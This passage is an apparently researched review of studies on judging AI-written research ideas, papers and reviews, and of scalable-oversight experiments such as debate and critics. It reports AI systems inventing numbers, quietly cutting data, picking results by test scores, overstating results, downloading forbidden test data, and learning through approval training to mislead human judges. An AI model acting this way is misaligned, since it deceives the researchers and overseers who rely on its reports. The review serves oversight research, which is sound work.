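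Si and colleagues think the main reason is that people reviewing a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once reviewers had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. Some AI proposals also included studies with human raters, which impressed reviewers, but the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. They did this for only six ideas, and leaving those out did not change the conclusions.

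Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean, because the AI ideas that people carried out had started with unusually high scores. Their expected effectiveness averaged 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, so regression to the mean should account for no more than about 0.5 of the 1.9 points. The agent's selection may also have contributed, because picking a few ideas out of hundreds by how good they look favours those that look better than they are.

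All the ideas were about prompting, which takes few resources to test, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may well propose ideas that hold up better when tested. The low agreement between reviewers is more likely to persist, since it doesn't depend on the model.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Comparing two ideas might be easier than scoring one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of methods from published AI papers. Each pair came from a single paper, so the same team had tested both methods under the same conditions. The researchers kept a pair only if the paper compared the methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. They dropped ties and required at least one method in each pair to be newer than the training data of the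 model they used. People checked the pairs against the original papers, which left 1,585 for testing.

Wen and colleagues used 45 pairs of methods on five topics in language technology for the comparison with experts. Five researchers who knew the topic read summaries of both methods, without results, and predicted which would perform better.

| Who predicted | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
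|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Most accurate expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. With so few pairs, the experts could still have some skill, because a group that is right 60% of the time would score this badly about one time in twelve.

The 60% figure is not good evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same answers they then scored. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing by coin toss would get about 69% right on average.

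The model was a version of GPT-4.1 that could look up earlier papers and had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs. It was right on 77% of the full test set, so the 45 pairs were probably harder than most. Without the training, it did no better than chance. Mathematically complex methods that didn't work often misled the experts, but not the model.

Results for published methods may be easier to predict than results for new ideas, so Wen and colleagues also tested the model on unpublished projects from the execution study. The model correctly predicted whether the new idea had beaten the standard method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

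An earlier test, BrainBench, suggested that language models could beat experts at predicting neuroscience results. People and models saw two versions of a published study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than their own task, because even a small trained model gets more than 80% right. Someone comparing the abstracts can also check whether the described results fit the methods, while a researcher choosing what to work on has no results to read.

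Journal editors did somewhat better than chance on a related task. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 editors and editorial board members read short pitches for management papers and judged which of four tiers of journal had published each one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The group's majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, and a small model trained on past publications was right 59.2%. Editors who were more senior, more confident or more familiar with the topic were no more accurate.

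The pitches left out the methods and results, which the journals had reviewed, so the editors had less information than they would have at work. The rank of the journal that published a study also reflects what other editors approved. A model that predicts this rank well may have learned which topics and framings editors at good journals prefer, and still be unable to predict which studies will find anything.

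### Recognising the author

Reviewers might mark an idea down because they think an AI wrote it. Si and colleagues tried to prevent this by making all the proposals read alike. In some 2026 studies, reviewers could often tell which ideas came from an AI, which gives a rough sense of how much knowing this affects their ratings.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had young researchers and three AI models write one-page plans for the same eight projects. Four physicists identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. They looked for signs such as overly neat structure, round-number timelines and missing citations, though they often interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. The physicists still gave the AI plans an average score of 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. Either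 they didn't penalise AI authorship much, or the AI plans were good enough to offset the penalty.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had 11 reviewers score AI proposals alongside papers that people published in 2026. Reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, but they also labelled the human papers as AI-written 39% of the time. They rated the AI proposals lower overall (38.5 against 49.5 out of 100), and the gap was widest on whether the idea would succeed (50.4 against 70.7).

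Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain these scores. Reviewers recognised proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash about as often as those from the other models, yet rated them above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. They gave the lowest ratings to Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals they recognised least often. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI because the human papers described finished work, and ideas that failed would mostly never have become papers. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest of 2026.

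To measure the effect of suspicion directly, researchers would have to label proposals "human" or "AI" at random. The medical experiment Sánchez describes did this with wrong advice, and the label made little difference.

AI reviewers seem to favour AI writing. In the physics study, two newer models correctly identified every plan's author and scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. One of them showed the same preference when it scored the plans before guessing the author. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in proposals by student teams. Human reviewers gave teams with and without AI help the same average score, while GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted teams 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence because the two groups of teams mostly worked on different questions. A laboratory that replaced its expert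 reviewers with AI ones might therefore reward a style of writing.

### Choosing and training by approval

Ratings that barely predict results are of little help even when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose ratings and results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. An idea rated z standard deviations above average will, on average, have results r × z standard deviations above average. In the execution study, r was about 0.17 for the effectiveness of AI ideas, though that estimate is very uncertain. With that correlation, the top-rated idea out of 100 would be rated about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected results would be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. With 10,000 ideas, that second figure would rise to only about 0.65.

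Training a system on expert approval could be worse than using approval to choose among its ideas, because the system can learn to produce whatever reviewers like. For instance, it might learn to promise ambitious human studies, since these raised scores before anyone had to carry them out.

Experts' preferences also vary. Reviewers in the 2024 study rewarded novelty, but scientists judging ideas close to their own work seem to prefer the familiar. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI ideas based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more likely to be true. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on these ratings. In biology, it predicted correctly 69% of the time which of two ideas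 a scientist would find more novel. This makes expert preferences easy to copy, but nobody ran the experiments, so the ratings don't show which ideas were good.

The same preference for familiar ideas complicates a conclusion in *IdeaTaste*. AI proposals that resembled no human paper from 2026 got especially low scores for expected success, and Zhong and colleagues infer that these were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right, but reviewers with this preference would also have given low scores to some good unfamiliar ideas.

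Where experiments are cheap, it makes more sense to train on results than on approval. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models records of past experiments improved their predictions of new ones, and using those predictions to choose experiments raised the best improvement found by 15.8%. Results are also an imperfect training signal. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that worked. Its average idea got better but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple ones. In some fields, including parts of alignment research, experiments may not reveal the failures that matter, so people depend more on approval.

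Experts can still be useful for rejecting ideas that are impossible or that someone has already tried. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews cited existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new, and anyone can check this by reading those papers. A laboratory could test whether its experts can do more than that by running a random sample of the ideas they rejected and comparing the results with those of the ideas they chose.

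## Expert review of papers written by AI

Someone judging a finished paper can read the results of the experiments, which they would have to guess if they were judging only the research idea. Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which a few specialists read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Reviewers rarely repeat the work, so they depend on what the authors chose to report.

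### What reviewers catch in human papers

Researchers have planted errors in papers to measure how many of them reviewers find. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt et al., 1998) gave 203 reviewers for a medical journal a paper with ten major errors, and the reviewers found about a third of the errors on average. In a similar trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008), 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors.

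Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each find a third of the errors, and the errors one reviewer misses are unrelated to those the others miss, together they find about 70%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Reviewers also disagree about which papers deserve to be published. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% and 50.6%; Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). If each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, that rate of disagreement would mean both accepted 12 or 13 of the same papers, compared with about six if they had picked at random. A committee's verdict is therefore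 somewhat informative, but one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and university researchers, comes up with a research idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and that the other two scored below it.

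The result shows that an AI could write a whole paper that three reviewers were willing to accept. It is much weaker evidence of the quality of the system's research. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The developers also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. They withdrew the successful paper after the reviews, as planned, so the organisers never made a final decision on it. The sample was also only three papers. If each had the workshop's usual 70% chance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result is consistent with both papers of average quality for the workshop and much weaker ones.

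The developers then reviewed the three papers themselves by the main conference's standards and rejected all of them. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) mentions one embarrassing mistake, where the system credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent test of the AI Scientist that found more serious problems. Coding errors caused five of the twelve experiments to fail, and four of the seven papers produced from the rest contained wrong or invented numbers.

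Sakana AI disclosed its two failures, but other developers may not. Since an AI paper costs little to produce, a company could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances.

### Graded by people who had studied the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers behind that paper to grade what the agent wrote. They designed this "shadow evaluation" to be a harder test than a few hours of review by a stranger. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

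They did this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data given to a type of model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing credit, and open web access. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

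The authors graded the results on the scales that conference reviewers use.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

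The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

The agents then gave up on those ideas too quickly. The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The tables agent tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours on little evidence, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method will fail.

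Neither agent started over when its approach failed. Each could ask another AI to review its drafts, and in about fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the model credit unspent, and they gradually lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

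Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research. Newer models may do better, and two questions are too few to show how well agents do AI research in general.

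The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A fairer design would have mixed in papers that people outside the team had written on the same questions. Still, bias is unlikely to fully explain the verdicts. The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections, and outsiders can easily confirm some of the faults, such as hand-picked examples and overlong papers. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and most of the material behind them so that others can check.

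### Why the graders could be confident

The authors had worked on the questions for months, so they knew which approaches were worth pursuing and how much evidence was needed to rule one out. A typical conference reviewer has a few hours and may not specialize in the topic. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the main arguments, not to verify every line.

The faults were also visible in the papers. Nguyen could see without inspecting any code that a few failed methods can't support a claim about all methods. The graders' confidence therefore doesn't show that they would have caught a hidden data mistake in a well-argued paper. None of the papers was good, so the review also didn't show whether the graders would have recognised a good one. If an agent had found a better answer by an unfamiliar route, the graders' own months of work might have made them slower to accept it.

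Other evaluators can be confident because they can check a measured result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported on two models that tried to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results, so a reader who had only the write-ups would have thought too highly of both attempts.

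In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The researchers could establish this only because they had the agents' code and logs, which record what an agent did at each step.

### What a paper leaves out

A paper can mislead readers even when every number in it is real. Machine-learning researchers set aside some data, called the test set, to measure how well a finished method works on new cases. Suppose a system tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 1,000 cases. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. If the paper reports only that method, readers can't distinguish it from a paper about a method that is slightly better than the rest.

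Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, found this problem in a later version of the AI Scientist and in another research system, Agent Laboratory. Each system runs several experiments and picks one to report, and both were using test scores to make that choice. The researchers collected five candidates from each system, ranked them by how well they did on the data used to develop them, and then reversed their test scores so that the best candidate appeared to have the worst score. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the best candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and the AI Scientist picked the worst candidate nearly half the time.

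Both systems also swapped or cut down the data without saying so in their papers. An earlier version of the study, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), gives an example. The researchers had secretly made 30% of the test answers wrong, so that an honest method could score only about 70%. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% without having looked at the answers in advance, but it had tested its method on only part of the data and didn't mention this in its paper.

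The researchers then tested whether an auditor could tell flawed projects from sound ones. Half of the projects had a flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The auditor was a language model, not a human expert, and it had rules describing the flaws it was looking for. The systems had produced some of these flaws, but the researchers had inserted others, including every case of test data leaking into training. The study therefore shows that the working files contain evidence missing from the papers. It doesn't show how well a person could find that evidence, or how well the auditor would detect kinds of flaws it had no rules for.

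*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial using the research system DiscoveryAgent, which saves a record of every step. The researchers used the system to produce a paper, planted errors in it that contradicted the code or logs, and gave eight people an hour each to find them. All eight had the paper and the code. Four also had the full records and an audit agent, an AI that could search the records and answer questions about them.

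| Average per person | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them. Having the code evidently didn't help them much when they had only an hour to read it. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny and the people who ran the trial had built the tool. The planted errors also favored the tool, because people without the logs had little chance of catching a claim that only the logs contradicted. The trial can't separate the benefit of having the records from the benefit of having an AI search them.

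People with the audit agent still had to judge its answers. In one session, the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure in the paper that suggested otherwise. The agent had mixed up two quantities, and it withdrew the claim. Of the 33 problems this group reported, only 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 may have been real faults in the original paper or false alarms.

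The audit agent also helped uncover a serious error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a task on protein mutations, against its instructions. The researchers found the round where this happened, restored the project to an earlier state and reran the rest with tighter controls.

How a system organises its records also affects whether auditors catch false claims. Queen and colleagues had AI auditors look for altered claims in reports from three research systems. In one report, a coverage figure had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. Three of the six auditors missed the change because the summary they found only pointed to another file that held the right number.

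### How good AI reviewers are

People who need an AI to search the records may also want one to review the paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

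In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something that should have been there. One deletion was a paper's statement that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether the researchers left out results they didn't like, but no system did. Individual systems also missed many errors that at least one other system caught.

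The 71% is hard to compare with the result from the medical trials, where human reviewers found about a third of the major errors. The papers and errors were different, and nobody gave Litvak's papers to human reviewers. The comparison may understate the AI's ability, because Litvak threw out a first set of errors that the models found too easily. On the other hand, the best system may have caught more errors partly because it commented so much. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't check how many of the extra ones were right.

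In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had each AI reviewer review the unaltered papers too. The best systems caught 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the clear-cut objections to the unaltered papers were false alarms. However, AI models did most of the scoring, and the researchers compared that scoring with a human's judgement on only one paper.

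The choice of model mattered a lot. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Letting a system check claims against their sources also helped. The researchers' own tool, Skepthical, had to fetch and read the papers that an astrophysics paper cited, and it caught 46.7% of the false statements about them. No other system caught more than 26.7%.

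Planted errors are usually specific mistakes in a known place. They don't test whether a reviewer can tell an important objection from a trivial one, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do this. Their AI reviewer had noticed the hand-picked data but listed it among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight.

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each of the 2,960 criticisms in the reviews was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as the best human reviewer.

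The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The models were weaker on the customs of particular subfields, lost track of material spread across long papers and several files, and exaggerated minor problems.

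The format probably helped the AI. The researchers told the models to make at most five criticisms and to back each one with quotations. Human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms, which left more room for small points, and nobody had asked the reviewers to back theirs with quotations. The format may also have revealed which criticisms came from an AI. But comparing the AI with the best human reviewer of each paper held it to a higher standard than the reviewers an author usually gets.

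### Can experts judge the reviews?

Judging a criticism is usually easier than finding the fault, because the reader already knows where to look. One AI reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study objected that a program for simulating molecules could fail when its data points were too similar. The reviewer quoted the line of code responsible and reported that running the code on such a case produced an error. A scientist can check this claim by running the same test.

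Rating the criticisms still takes a lot of time. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on it, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, rating the 51 comments that Litvak's best system produced per paper would take about eight hours. The ratings also couldn't be checked against an independent answer, so the scientists may have dismissed some correct objections.

Expert raters also see only the criticisms that reviewers made. If every AI reviewer overlooks a missing statement, the raters have no criticism of it to approve or reject. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it might seem to, because they tend to make the same points. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. Still, Litvak's pooled result shows that a mixture of systems can catch much more than any one of them.

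AI reviewers may do worse on papers written to please them. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers noted signs of fabrication but still gave scores high enough for acceptance, so an editor who looked only at the scores would have missed their concerns.

Their own paper models mathematically how such habits could spread. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and y the share of reviews that judge papers by superficial signs. In the model, an author gains α + βy by writing for acceptance, and a reviewer gains γ + κx by reviewing superficially. When α and γ are negative but β and κ are large enough, careful research and careful reviewing reinforce each other when x and y are low, and the bad habits reinforce each other when x and y are high.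 A field can then get stuck in the bad habits, because an author or reviewer who changes alone is worse off. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows how a field could get stuck this way, not that any field has.

AI can already produce research faster than people can read it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira describe giving groups of agents a topic and telling them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have read, and a proof assistant has checked some of the proofs. They estimate that reviewing all the output would take them months.

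## Experiments in helping people check stronger machines

More reviewers could clear Gusev and Bernal Neira's backlog, which is partly due to slow reading. But adding reviewers doesn't help when they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge the output of systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods use AI to help with the checking, and most rely on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

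### Is checking easier than making?

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code, but other people can quickly tell whether the site works.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify AI systems' contributions to alignment research. Christiano appeals to experience in research and development, where he says checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". If that also holds for alignment research, people could hand much of it to AI and keep what is good.

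John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth expects that anyone who researched a household item in depth, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, would usually find faults that make life worse and that the buyer would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem with safety research by AI, because people who don't know what to look for will accept work that is bad in ways they can't see.

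The refrigerator example shows that checking a product can be hard, but not that it is harder than making one. Few people could build a better refrigerator than the one they bought. But a buyer loses little from a hidden fault in a refrigerator, while someone who relies on a powerful AI system could lose a great deal from a single hidden fault.

Checking work isn't always easier than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. A checker can refuse any program they can't follow and ask for a clearer one. They will then reject some good programs, and they can still accept one that looks clear but contains a trick.

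### Critics, debates and smaller parts

An AI critic shows people where to look for flaws, as the audit agent for research papers did. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues for using critics on large computer programs. One model writes the program, another lists possible flaws and their locations, and a person checks each item before judging the program. If the critic misses flaws, its short list may make a bad program look sound.

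In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. Each writes an argument and replies to the other's, usually for several rounds. A person then reads the exchange and picks a winner. If developers train the systems to win, the training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes, and the judge can concentrate on the point in dispute instead of the whole argument. This works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, at least in front of that judge.

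People can also split a task until they can judge each part. Christiano described an extreme version called HCH, in which a person does a little of the work and passes the remaining questions to a few AI helpers, who do the same with theirs, until every question is small enough to answer directly. The 2026 trial on default judgments used a much more modest version. Reviewers checked each ruling one requirement at a time and caught most of the AI's mistakes.

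Small errors add up when a task has many parts. If a checker judges each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated, they get all 20 right only 67% of the time. Some faults also involve more than one part, as when two clauses of a contract are each sensible but contradict each other.

### Early successes

To score the judges, researchers need questions that somebody can answer. In an approach called sandwiching, they use questions that specialists can answer but the judges can't, and a model whose ability falls between the two groups'.

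In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested whether people answered questions better when they could chat with a language model. Participants answered factual questions from the MMLU test and questions about long stories from the QuALITY collection. For the stories they had five minutes, too little to read the text in full. On both tests, people with the model did better than people alone and better than the model alone. Participants described asking the model for specific facts and cross-examining it, and Bowman and colleagues thought these tactics had helped.

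The first debate experiments also went well. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters who had read a story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

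In both experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story. Quotations from it give the judge solid evidence. A dispute over a step of reasoning that the judge can't follow may offer no such evidence, so these results are less informative about judging a system whose advantage is better reasoning.

The single adviser was also a weak baseline for debate because it was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed it would be right only half the time, whereas real systems are usually right, so a judge who believes them does well. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that chose which answer to defend (open consultancy), with weaker AI models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage over this adviser. Compared with open consultancy, debate made judges more accurate when the stronger model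 was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's showed a similar pattern.

### Training on approval

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to check them. Usually, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. The model may then learn to give answers that raters like rather than correct ones.

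In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win human approval on questions about QuALITY stories and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within about three to ten minutes. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

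In the arithmetic of overriding, this means that d, the share of errors that the checker catches, fell, and the error rate did not fall to make up for it. Some of the trained models' faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators ran, and the code had become harder to read. People with more time might have caught more. Rewarding the models for approval was enough to produce these results, without anyone telling them to deceive.

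### What the judges already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts of Bowman's experiment to see whether cross-examining the model had helped. Across 399 attempts at MMLU questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not with the QuALITY stories.

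Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would make the pair more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spotted a flaw in what the model wrote. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right on 70% of questions whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 79%, nine points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the gain falls to 1.5 points.

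The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also doesn't apply to the stories, where participants had little prior knowledge. But it makes the factual half of an influential result poor evidence that people can evaluate a stronger model's arguments.

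Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions on topics most people know very little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The models answered 75% of the questions correctly, but the researchers told participants only that the AI was right most of the time.

The first experiment had 192 participants, who answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. Participants were right 55% of the time before using the model. Afterwards, they were right 73% of the time if they had read both arguments and 69% if they hadn't. Neither group beat the model's 75%, and the group that hadn't read the arguments was significantly below it. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat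 and colleagues, 2025), reports that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

Each participant got one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. The overall accuracy implies that they also answered wrongly on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. At those rates, people would improve on a model's accuracy only if it was wrong more than about a third of the time. The 72 correct answers also slightly overstate how well participants could correct the model. In 20 of these conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. With a more consistent model, they would have fewer contradictions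 to catch.

The second experiment gave people far better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, paid them at least $17.50 per question, and had them work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer. The list was meant to turn one hard judgement into several easy ones. For example, one problem asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the list suggested looking up the two Lojban verbs used in the options.

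| | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with the AI's list of questions | 73% |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% |

At 20 minutes a question, the research comes to about 1,700 hours. People would have done slightly better if they had believed the AI every time. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, although in the first wave of 67 people, the group with the list did significantly worse. In the second wave, when people were paid a bonus for right answers, there was no difference.

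After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many took finding no contradiction as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and here it often wouldn't have. Specialists thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 had suggested for its own wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

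Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what a person already believes. Some of the initial trust was reasonable, since the AI was usually right, but 20 minutes of research did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

These results come from lay judges, two-choice questions and models from 2023, and the researchers say the results offer little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight as a whole. Experts might do much better, and neither experiment tried a debate of several rounds. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any scalable oversight method had done better than with open consultancy by a leading model. The earlier debate results don't qualify, because their adviser was wrong half the time.

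### Finding the actual flaw

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Most experiments would count that as a success, although the same bad reason might lead the judge to reject a right answer next time. To measure how often judges reject wrong answers for the right reason, researchers need wrong answers whose flaws they already know.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of such material, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Each contains long worked answers. Experts marked which answers were correct and, for nearly all of the flawed ones, located or described the mistake. A checker's two tasks are to say whether an answer or sentence is flawed and to name the flaw.

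The table compares the best AI model on each task with human experts. The first two columns use the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a checker accepts flawed work or rejects correct work. The last two give the share of flaws the checker named correctly.

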